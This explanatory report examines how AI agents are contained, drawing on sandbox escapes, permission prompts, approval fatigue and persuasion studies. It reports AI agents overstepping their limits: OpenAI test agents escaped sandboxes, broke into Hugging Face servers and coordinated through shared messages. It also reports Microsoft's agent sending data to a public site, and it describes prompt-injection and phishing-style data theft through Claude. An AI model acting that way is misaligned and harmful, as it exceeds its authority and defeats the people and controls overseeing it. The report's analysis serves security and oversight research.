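Nearly eight weeks passed between the first signs and the decision to stop the tests. OpenAI attributes part of the delay to poor communication. The people who led the response in early July did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance.

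The agents were looking for the benchmark's answers, which they thought Hugging Face might have. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, gained administrator-level access to a group of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were involved. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

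One outer layer, OpenAI's network controls, did hold for a time. On 9 July, they blocked an agent from reaching the internet after it had gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. The agent got out only through the package service, which the controls had to allow, so network controls can be no more secure than the services they let agents use.

The conditions of the test made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products so that it could measure what the models could do. The benchmark also gave the agents reason to look for other ways to succeed, because its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198.

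In a later test, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack the infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This is reassuring about how often an ordinary agent would try to escape, but it doesn't show that the sandbox would hold if one tried, which developers need to know if they rely on it to contain a misbehaving model.

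OpenAI's monitors, which check models' reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these tests. OpenAI says that if they had been, they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in.

### Agents told to escape

The UK AI Security Institute built a benchmark to test whether agents can escape from containers with known weaknesses. It found that leading models could escape by exploiting some of those weaknesses.

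Trail of Bits tried a harder version, in which nobody had planted a weakness. One of its engineers asked GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model specialised in security work, to escape from the kind of virtual machine he normally used to isolate software. Trail of Bits counts three escapes, though the first crashed the engineer's computer before the agent had finished. The engineer updated the software further after each escape, and the agent eventually got out using flaws that nobody had reported. The agent did not escape from Firecracker, a system designed to expose as little software as possible to the programs inside. It crashed the computer again, however, and the engineer thinks it might have escaped with more time.

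This was one person's trial on one computer, so it cannot show how often such escapes would succeed elsewhere. But it shows that keeping a standard virtual machine up to date may not be enough to contain an agent that has several hours to work. Models have since improved. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two newer OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. In those runs, safeguards were off, there were no active defenders, and the models started with some extra access.

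### Poor engineering or too much to defend?

Many security practitioners blame the AI companies for these incidents. Experts in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) attribute them to preventable weaknesses in the test environments. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) describes earlier cases, including one in which a misconfigured firewall let an agent scan systems beyond the network it was testing. In the same article, one practitioner complained of "fear-mongering" by the AI companies. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, thinks a freely downloadable model from 2025 could have escaped much the same way if someone had given it the right tools. He thinks people are surprised only because they assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were better.

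The cryptographer Matthew Green also criticizes OpenAI's response in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). He points out that one team saw the message board in late May and did nothing, and that the company acted only when the agents' traffic crashed the package service. Even then, it rebuilt the service without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. OpenAI's own report confirms that agents later used a recently published kernel flaw to extend their control.

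Green raises another problem with giving agents separate sandboxes. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green notes that OpenAI's agents left instructions for one another in the shared package service, which changed what the recipients did. One agent held back from running code on Hugging Face because it had no authorisation, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Green compares this to a worm, a malicious program that spreads between computers, and warns that personal agents could pass on harmful instructions through email or shared documents. A sandbox around each agent would not prevent this if the agents can all read and write in the same place.

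On the other side, Trail of Bits argues that an ordinary virtual machine has "simply too much attack surface", meaning too much software that an agent can probe for flaws. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) endorsed that conclusion in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*. Large programs nearly always contain undiscovered flaws, and boundaries built from such programs have been safe largely because skilled people needed a long time to find and combine those flaws. OpenAI now advises organisations to stop assuming that limits on human attackers' attention and coordination will constrain a sophisticated attack. It also advises against assuming that any single control is "fully robust".

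Anthropic's four incidents support the practitioners, since a correct network setting would have prevented them all. OpenAI's case supports them only in part. Separate logins and quick patching would have made the agents' work harder, and a proper response in May would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But no check of the settings would have revealed the unknown flaws in the package service.

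A critic can reply that OpenAI should never have given agents access to a large program with its own internet connection, and could, for instance, have installed a fixed set of packages in advance. That would suit an agent with a fixed job that never needs new software, such as the airline's agent. But an agent that handles arbitrary programming tasks may need packages nobody expected, and each new service that supplies them enlarges the trusted base.

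More hopefully, Anthropic reports that the established isolation tools in its products, including hypervisors and gVisor, had all been dependable, while the company's own additions had failed. Its main example of a failure is the proxy that let Claude Cowork send a user's files to an attacker through an approved destination. The company advises developers to rely on software that has survived years of attacks.

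That advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. The proxy correctly enforced a rule that was too broad, so the example is more relevant to writing policies than to the reliability of new code. Anthropic published the observation in May 2026, three months before Trail of Bits reported its escapes from a virtual machine that used equally well-established software. Software that has withstood years of attacks by people may not withstand agents that can spend hours searching it for flaws without a break.

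Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take a position between the two camps. They agree that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in and that OpenAI failed to use them. But they do not think this makes controlling agents a solved problem, because the methods will have to improve as agents do. They also acknowledge having been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions.

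This middle position fits the evidence best. Firecracker's better showing suggests that a smaller trusted base helps, as Anderson's panel argued in 1972. Some developers also try to prove their isolation software correct. Even a boundary that an agent can eventually break is useful if breaking it takes long enough for someone to notice and stop the run. Trail of Bits' agent worked for about 12 hours on its last escape, so an alert within the first hour would have left plenty of time to stop it, while the agents at OpenAI had weeks.

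## What harm can pass through permitted actions and advice?

Even an unbreakable sandbox has to let something out, because an agent that can't affect anything is useless. Claude Cowork, for example, has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so Anthropic put the servers' address on the sandbox's allowlist.

### An approved destination

The service at that address also stores files for anyone with an account. This made possible the theft described earlier, in which Claude uploads a user's files to an attacker's account. Allowing the address also allowed Claude to send files to strangers, although nobody had decided to permit that.

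Anthropic, which used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, now describes each entry as a "capability grant" that covers every function a program can reach at that destination. By the same reasoning, a developer who approves a code-hosting site so that an agent can download libraries may also have allowed the agent to publish the company's code there.

Removing the entry would have disabled the product, so Anthropic narrowed what the entry grants. A proxy now inspects traffic to the service and passes on only requests that carry the token issued to that session, which blocks uploads that use an attacker's credentials. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because software can identify where a request came from only there. Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other program. An agent with full control of the virtual machine could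 presumably get around the proxy.

Developers can repeat this repair for a few services whose functions they know. It is much harder to apply to an agent that browses the web, where any site with a comment box or sign-up form can receive data. Anthropic warns that such thefts are also hard to find afterwards, because the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

### A harmful request from the right person

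During an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt. The prompt came in an email that looked like a colleague's request for help, and most of it described a routine task. One step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs with the same prompt.

A check on the user's intent, such as Claude Code's judge, could not have helped, because the user's instructions included the transfer. A policy written from the request, as Progent's are, would probably have permitted the transfer for the same reason. Even a confirmation message might have failed, since the employee believed the task was legitimate. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

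Limiting what an agent can reach works regardless of what the user intended. If Claude can't read the credentials, or can't contact unknown addresses, the theft fails whoever asked for it. But both limits have gaps. Some employees need an agent that can use their cloud credentials, and a thief might have got past the network limit by sending the credentials to an approved service, as in the Cowork case.

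After the exercise, Anthropic staff shared the working prompt on Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Anthropic then added a marker to the thread so that it could tell if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Confinement and the confused deputy

Lampson described the general form of these problems in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. If the program does its job badly, the customer can use the wrong results as evidence for a complaint. But the program may also leak the data to the program's owner, and the customer will generally see no sign of it. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

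Forbidding the program to call any other program would prevent leaks, but Lampson considered this rule impractical because programs need an operating system and their owners need to bill for their use. He used the bill as an example of a legitimate channel, an output that the program needs but can misuse. A dishonest program could encode private data in the amount it charges. If the bill can take any of 1,024 values, it can carry log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Lampson thought restricting the form of bills could cut the leak to somewhere between a few bits and a few tens of bits, but stopping it completely would be much harder.

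Programs can also leak information through covert channels, which nobody meant for communication. A program might signal to its owner by making a shared computer run faster or slower. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975 that designers could close the legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones would slow computers down unreasonably. For agents, the legitimate channels are probably the bigger worry. A page of ordinary prose can carry thousands of bits, so an agent that writes emails can leak information through them without using a covert channel.

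Lampson's remedy for the bill was to have the customer work out the charge from a published price list, so that the program could only accept it or refuse the job. Anthropic's proxy applies the same idea to one part of a request, by fixing which credentials it may carry. At the airline, a gate can set every detail of a refund, because the booking record determines the amount and the recipient, but it can't do this for an email that the agent has to compose.

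*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler had permission to write to its own directory, which held its usage statistics and also the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. That user had no permission to change the file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

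Hardy blames the permission system, not the compiler's code or the user. The compiler had permissions from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, but no way to specify which to use. A list of forbidden file names would have needed an update for every new sensitive file. Hardy's solution is the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would write to that file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not direct the debugging output there.

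Capabilities help less when the deputy is a language model. A compiler's code determines which token it uses for each purpose, but a model chooses based on everything it has read, so it can use its user's token for an attacker's purpose. In the exercise at Anthropic, the employee was entitled to read the credentials and passed the request on in good faith. Capabilities would have prevented that theft only if the developer had withheld a capability that the task didn't need.

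### Systems that only answer questions

One response to these difficulties is to build an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines this approach, which appeals to people who doubt that anyone can reliably give a very capable system safe goals. An oracle loses less from isolation than an agent does because it can do much of its work without tools or a network connection. A person can also reject a bad answer before anyone acts on it. Even so, the paper found that this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

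Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even a perfectly isolated oracle affects the world through its answers, because people act on them. They mainly worry that a very capable oracle could manipulate its users into giving it more control, but a mistaken answer can also cause harm when someone follows it. That person acts with their own permissions, so a gate on the model's tool calls can't block the action.

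The low-bandwidth oracle, one of two designs Armstrong and O'Rourke propose to prevent manipulation, may choose only from a list of answers that people have judged safe. A gate can enforce the list exactly, as it would an allowlist of tools. If the list contains company names, the oracle can predict which share price will rise most but can't add an argument. Its answer can still do harm, since investors who act on the prediction may make it come true.

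Safe answers can also become dangerous in combination, much as Spera found with agents' abilities. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, and have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could get the first 5 bits from one oracle and the last 5 from another. Each oracle picks one of 32 safe messages, but the combined answer is one of 1,024 messages whose safety nobody has assessed.

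The counterfactual oracle can write any answer, but it gets no reward for answers that people read. On rare, random occasions, software hides the answer from everyone, waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where F is the outcome, o is the answer, and I is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 otherwise. The score S could be −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o is the expected value of F. An oracle that maximises R therefore reports its best estimate of F and gets no reward for manipulating readers.

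That estimate describes what would happen if nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated this with 26 fictional companies whose profits responded to published predictions. A company that would have made a profit of 6 made 7.8 after the oracle publicly predicted 6. With training, the oracle's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. The design also requires questions that software can score. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tries the treatment whenever the answer is hidden. And the argument assumes that the system maximises exactly this reward, which nobody can currently confirm by inspecting a large trained model.

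### How well people reject bad advice

An ordinary chatbot has neither of these protections, so its users have to spot the bad answers themselves. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how well people do this in three experiments with 1,372 participants. Participants solved reasoning problems, and some could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people without the chatbot answered about 46% of questions correctly. People with access to it answered 71% correctly when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong.

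The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that people who used a chatbot accepted 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Using it also made them more confident, even when it had misled them. In another experiment, faulty advice lowered people's accuracy even though Shaw and Nave paid them for correct answers and told them after each question whether they were right.

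Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people learn which assistants to distrust only if somebody tells them the right answers. In one experiment with 420 students, some discussed five questions with an assistant that was either right on all of the first four or wrong on all of them. On the fifth, the assistant argued against a correct answer that students had held with an average confidence of 95%. The table gives the share of students who gave up that answer.

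| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn it | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record had no clear effect, since the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance. With feedback, a good record made the assistant more dangerous the one time it was wrong. A wrapper can't supply this feedback unless it already has the correct answer. Jones and colleagues note that in ordinary life, feedback on financial or career advice comes late, and many other causes affect the outcome.

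A better display may not help much either. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. With one interface, people followed 68% of the right advice and 56% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77% of the right advice and 65% of the wrong. The second interface led people to follow more advice but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice also makes people less willing to admit they don't know something, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy.

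However, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites evidence that people adopt moral advice less often when the AI justifies it badly. Most of these experiments also used low-stakes puzzles, and Jones and colleagues' participants were psychology students. A doctor or an engineer working in a familiar field may do better. But readers who judge advice by its reasons would still accept a wrong answer that the model justified well.

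### Advice from a model that tries to persuade

The risk is greater if the model is trying to change someone's mind, whether because an attacker has manipulated it or because its training went wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the first of four studies, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved ratings by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another study, the AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

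In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether such conversations also change what people do. They recruited 14,779 British adults, some of whom talked for about seven minutes with a model that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another, mainly among people who already sympathised with the cause.

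Researchers in both studies told their models to persuade, so the results don't show how often an ordinary assistant would try. They also paid the participants, and signing a petition takes little effort. Still, a model that can get strangers to sign petitions can probably get some users to run a command or forward a file, which the software would record as an authorised action by an authorised person.

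A wrapper can make a model less persuasive by restricting the form of its messages. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' second study, a model held to the debaters' typing speed and message length, about 50 words every minute and a half, lost roughly 4 points of its effect and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. When Jones and colleagues gave some students a bare hint with no conversation, 17% gave up their correct answer, compared with 42% of those who talked with the assistant. A gate can enforce limits like these exactly by counting words or sending fixed sentences. But the restricted model was still about as persuasive as a champion debater, and a bare hint does little for a user who needs an explanation.

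### Answers a gate can check

A gate can also check an answer's content if a fixed procedure can tell good answers from bad ones. Such checks achieve far more for some kinds of output than for others.

| Output | What a fixed check can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A drug dose | The amount is within the safe range for that drug and patient | Whether the patient needs the drug |
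| A formal proof | Every step follows from the axioms | Whether the theorem answers the question people had in mind |
| A large code change | The program compiles and passes its tests | How it behaves in cases the tests don't cover |
| A research plan | The budget and timetable add up | Whether the research is worth doing |
| A business strategy | The document contains the required parts | Whether the strategy will work |

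As with the airline's refund, someone can write the rule for a drug dose in advance, and the facts needed to apply it are on record. Checking the dose prevents an overdose but not a harmless-looking prescription for the wrong illness.

A formal proof is the best case, because the check stays simple even when the proof is extremely complicated. A proof checker is a program that confirms each step by fixed rules, so it rejects an invalid step whether the proof came from an honest model or a manipulative one. People still have to read the theorem itself, but it is usually far shorter than the proof.

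Code is harder to check. Lampson thought that the only general technical remedy for programs that don't perform as advertised was to certify them, but by Rice's theorem no checker can do this for every program. Developers can ask a model for a proof along with the code, but somebody must first state precisely what the code should do. For a large change to an old system, that may be more work than writing the code. Mistakes can also cause harm after the agent's sandbox has closed, because once a company adopts the code, it runs with the company's permissions.

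There is almost no way to check a research plan in advance. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest testing an oracle's recommendation by funding the project it chooses along with a random one from the same list, and comparing the results. Repeating this over many projects could show whether the oracle chooses better than chance. But it would be slow and expensive, and would reveal little about any single plan. Someone would also have to judge which project had done better. Companies can rarely run even this comparison on a strategy, because they can follow only one at a time.

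A person then has to judge the answer, and people do this best when they already know something about the subject. On the first questions that Jones and colleagues' students discussed, where they had been very sure of their own answers, the assistant changed their minds 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the questions they were least sure of, it was as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. People often ask for a strategy or a research plan because they couldn't have written it themselves, so they are likely to be less able to judge what they get.

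## Why do users and operators widen an agent's permissions?

A gate or a sandbox protects people only while they leave it switched on. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts turned off. Probably few of those users wanted a less safe agent, but answering prompts takes time, and the more an agent can do, the more work is held up until the user answers.

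### The price of a pause

If a person needs 30 seconds to read a request, decide, and return to other work, 20 requests take 10 minutes and 500 take more than four hours.

Agents can complete increasingly long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest estimates of how long a task agents can complete half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. It doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time barely depends on how one handles uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The estimates in hours are less certain, and one plausible kind of error would move them by a factor of 2.3 in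 either direction.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these hours measure how long a human expert would need for the task. They don't show how long the agent runs or how often it asks permission. If the agent asked once for every three minutes of expert work, a one-hour task would produce 20 requests and a 27-hour task would produce 540. At 30 seconds each, those 540 requests would take four and a half hours to answer.

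On that assumption, in both cases answering requests takes a sixth of the time the expert would need for the task, so the long task is still well worth handing over. But the user has to be there to answer the requests. An agent may also work much faster than the expert. If it could finish the 27-hour task in three hours, waiting for approvals would more than double that time.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that under the product's original settings, users "can't kick off a large task and walk away". A developer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. If it had stopped at 10:05 to ask a question, nobody would have been awake to answer, and the night's work would not have been done. A refusal late in a long task can waste just as much time if the earlier work is useless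 without the last step.

### From approving to watching

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Within weeks, Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many. Users approved about 93% of requests in the company's earlier figures, and that share has since reached 97%.

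The approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, but Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands provides more direct evidence. Human testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no projects of their own at stake and may have been less careful than working developers, but that wouldn't explain why they blocked a smaller share later in the session.

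Users push back more often on larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some users probably just prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangers, but it does suggest that they read the plans.

Many users also rewrite the policy. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. These rules are often very broad: according to Anthropic, 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. The second kind is nearly as permissive as the first, because the agent can write the program itself. A gate with either kind of rule still enforces its policy perfectly, but the policy no longer forbids much.

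Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic infers that, as they gain experience, people stop approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

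That is a reasonable way to supervise a programmer, and the higher interruption rate suggests that experienced users haven't stopped paying attention. But the interruptions seem to have little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). An interruption may also come too late, because a user who sees an email go out can't recall it. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public API are irreversible, so watching is more defensible for ordinary work than for the rare actions that can't be undone.

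People also seem to supervise complicated work less closely. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones. Claude classified the calls and tended to overcount human involvement, so the true figures are probably lower.

Users could well widen permissions further even if models stopped improving. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of Claude Code's longest turns (the top 0.1%) rose smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, without jumping when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that its models can already handle more independence than people give them. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when many new users arrived, and the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds throughout.

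### Fewer checks inside a firm boundary

Giving up on approvals can be sensible. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, D the damage it would do, q the share of harmful actions a reviewer catches, and c the cost of reviewing one action. A review is worthwhile if q × p × D is greater than c.

Suppose one action in 10,000 would do $50,000 of damage, and the reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, so a 30-second review costs about 83 cents. A perfect reviewer prevents an average of $5 of damage per action, far more than the review costs. A reviewer who catches 17% of harmful actions, as the testers did early in their sessions, prevents 85 cents of damage per action and roughly breaks even. A reviewer who catches 5% prevents 25 cents, which is less than the review costs.

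Now suppose a sandbox limits the damage to a spoiled working copy worth $500. Even a perfect reviewer then prevents only 5 cents of damage per action on average. A firm outer boundary can therefore justify dropping most of the checks inside it, provided that D has actually fallen. The sandbox doesn't limit damage done through permitted services, so checking messages and payments may still be worthwhile by the same calculation.

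Anthropic designed Claude Code's sandbox with this exchange in mind. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports an 84% fall in permission prompts among the company's own staff, so other users may see a different reduction. According to the article, the boundary has to cover both files and the network. Without the network limit, a manipulated agent could send the user's keys to an attacker, and without the file limit, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

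The software still enforces fixed rules, but where it once ensured that a person approved each command, it now ensures that no command reaches beyond certain folders and destinations. The agent can damage anything inside them without asking. That is probably a good trade-off for a programmer who keeps earlier versions of every file.

A sandbox still takes work to use, though. Claude Code asks the user for permission when a program tries to reach a new destination, so a tired user can widen the boundary one approval at a time. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability.

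Whether wider permissions seem worth the risk also depends on who is deciding. A developer who turns off approval prompts saves their own time, while the damage may fall on their employer or its customers. This gives the operator, meaning the organisation that runs the agent, a reason to set limits that individual users can't remove. But operators also feel pressure to widen permissions, because delays cost them money, and competition between firms can add to that pressure.

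### A judge in place of a person

Anthropic automated the approvals where no boundary could limit the damage enough. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced this feature in March as a preview for some customers. All users had access by July, and in August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

In auto mode, fixed rules still let the agent read files and edit those in its project. A model-based judge reviews most other actions, such as terminal commands and web requests, to check whether the user authorised them. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job". The agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to someone else. The judge should block this because the user never named that job.

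The judge catches about 83% of such overeager actions. With manual approval, the software guaranteed that no command outside the permitted list ran until a person had approved it, though not that the person had read it. Users who switched to auto mode gave up that guarantee, since commands can run there without a person's approval. But if the test with planted commands is a guide, auto mode is more likely to stop a dangerous command, because the judge blocked far more of them than the testers did.

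Whether auto mode widens an agent's permissions depends on what the user did before. It restricts the agent if the user had turned off all the checks. It also suspends rules that would let any command or any Python program through, which reduces the authority that users had given the agent. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully, and still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

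Anthropic also compared the two methods in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. This supports the test result only weakly, because users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

People and judges also fail in different ways, which the average doesn't show. Tired people miss different things on different days, but every user of auto mode relies on much the same judge, so an attacker who finds a blind spot in it can use it against all of them. Rehberger's attack on the judge shows that such blind spots exist.

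Anthropic has tried to restore some firm limits by adding "hard denies", categories of action that the judge may never approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside party. The user has to leave auto mode to run such an action. But the judge must still recognise that an action belongs to one of these categories. In a test from before this change, the judge missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

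Some operators have made the same exchange for their whole workforce. The health company Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees and no longer relies on hand-maintained allowlists of commands. At Gusto, a software company, permission fatigue had been pushing engineers toward turning the checks off entirely. Anthropic reports that employees who use auto mode at its business customers submit about 25% more code changes, though this may be because the keenest programmers adopted it first.

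### Claude Cowork moves out of its virtual machine

Anthropic gave the first version of Claude Cowork a boundary that nobody could waive. It later loosened the system by moving the control loop and some connectors outside that boundary, but impatience with approvals was not the reason. The two changes affected the agent's authority differently.

The control loop is the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. Moving it out of the virtual machine and onto the user's own system changed the form of the agent's authority more than it increased that authority, because the agent's code still runs inside the virtual machine. But the loop handles text that an attacker may have written, so a flaw in it could presumably do more damage than before. This makes the loop a larger part of the trusted base.

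The connectors are a clearer case of widened permissions. Some couldn't work inside the virtual machine, and Anthropic found the others hard to audit there and prone to break after updates. Administrators now limit connectors by choosing which to enable, instead of relying on the virtual machine to contain them all. Anthropic could have kept every connector inside it by offering fewer, but the product would have been less useful to customers.

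### Microsoft takes the controls away from the agent

Microsoft instead tightened the restrictions on its Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in systems on Microsoft's cloud. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026) describes the redesign. In the first version, the agent's programs ran on the same machine as its credentials and the software meant to control it. Microsoft changed this because of four incidents, none of which involved an attacker.

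| What the agent did | Microsoft's safeguard now |
|---|---|
| Replaced an expired login with a new one, which it asked a researcher to approve | The real credentials and the login software stay outside the agent's virtual machine |
| Sent a test screenshot to a public website to have the text read | The virtual machine's network blocks every destination not expressly allowed |
| Saved a customer's secret to its memory, with a note never to use it | A filter, still on trial, removes secrets before the model reads them |
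| Shut down a machine after three of five safety checks, when the logs became unavailable | A person must approve every change, and the software blocks deletions |

The agent can act freely inside its virtual machine, but its programs receive only a stand-in for each credential. A proxy outside the virtual machine exchanges the stand-in for the real credential, for a single use at one destination. The agent's authority also depends on who is asking, so someone who may only view a system can't use the agent to change it. This guards against the confused deputy problem that Hardy described.

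All of this narrowed what the agent can reach, but Microsoft's purpose was to let it do more without asking. Microsoft argues that a person who has to approve every meaningful action is "still operating the system one click at a time". The company is therefore building a guard that scores each change by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is. Low-risk changes would go ahead, and the rest would wait for a person's approval. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of the design. For changes the guard rates low-risk, the company, too, would be replacing a fixed requirement for approval with an estimate that can be wrong.

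Customers can also loosen the limits. Microsoft's documentation advises them to start by having a person approve what the agent proposes, and to let it act autonomously once they are "confident in the pattern". In June 2026, the documentation still listed unrestricted network access as the default, although it recommended that setting only for short-lived test systems. The August article describes network access as blocked by default, which may be a recent change or may not apply to every customer.

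Microsoft found, and has since fixed, two flaws in even the firm controls. The agent could perform a blocked action by a different route, and an approved connector could later start doing more without anyone noticing.

### Tools, services and agents

People argued about whether AI systems could stay limited under this pressure long before there were products that could test the question. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* recounts how Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2012 that the default picture of very capable AI should be a tool that works out answers and leaves people to act on them.

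In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern argued that agents would outcompete tools because a system is slower and worth less if people have to approve and carry out every action. Gwern also argued that a tool would be less intelligent, because a system that acts can learn from the results and learn how to learn.

*Reframing Superintelligence*, by the engineer Eric Drexler, offered another alternative in 2019. It argued that AI could match or exceed people at every kind of work as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task and bounded resources. One service could even develop new services. No single system would need broad, lasting goals of its own. Drexler did not predict that nobody would build agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later passage in which Drexler wrote that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed,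 not debated", and answers that people could perhaps retrain even an isolated tool into a general agent.

The usage figures support Gwern's economic argument. Claude Code at first asked for approval before any consequential action, and users wrote rules to avoid these requests until Anthropic automated the approval decisions. Microsoft is also trying to remove the approval step. But the figures don't show whether a purely advisory system would be less intelligent, and Gwern's argument doesn't imply that the winning agents will be unrestricted. Both companies removed people from individual decisions while putting firmer limits around the agent's programs.

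Those limits look more like the world Drexler described, especially Microsoft's credentials, which expire after one operation. Most use is also modest so far, as the 45-second median turn suggests. But Drexler proposed to bound the task, while a sandbox bounds only what the agent can reach, whatever task the user gives it. An agent with a command line can do the work of many separate services without anyone having to build and connect them. Even if developers built them separately, Spera's result on combined abilities means that limits on each service would not by themselves limit what the services could do together.

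Gwern therefore seems right about approvals, which take effort from the user every time. Drexler's bounded tasks have worked where an operator can specify the job, as at the airline, but users with open-ended work have not chosen them. These users accept a boundary that somebody sets once and rarely interrupts them, until it blocks something they want, as Cowork's did with connectors.

Most of this evidence comes from programming, which accounts for nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic studied. Programmers can run tests and restore old versions, so they risk less than most people when they stop approving each step. Lawyers and accountants may need almost as long to check an agent's work as to do it themselves. That could make them slower to trust the agent or quicker to give up checking.

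## Does competition between developers loosen the limits?

Users widen an agent's permissions mainly to save time, but developers choose the settings that users start with. A developer whose agent keeps stopping to ask for permission may lose customers to one whose agent doesn't. An influential model of this kind of pressure describes a race for a much bigger prize than customers.

### A race with one winner

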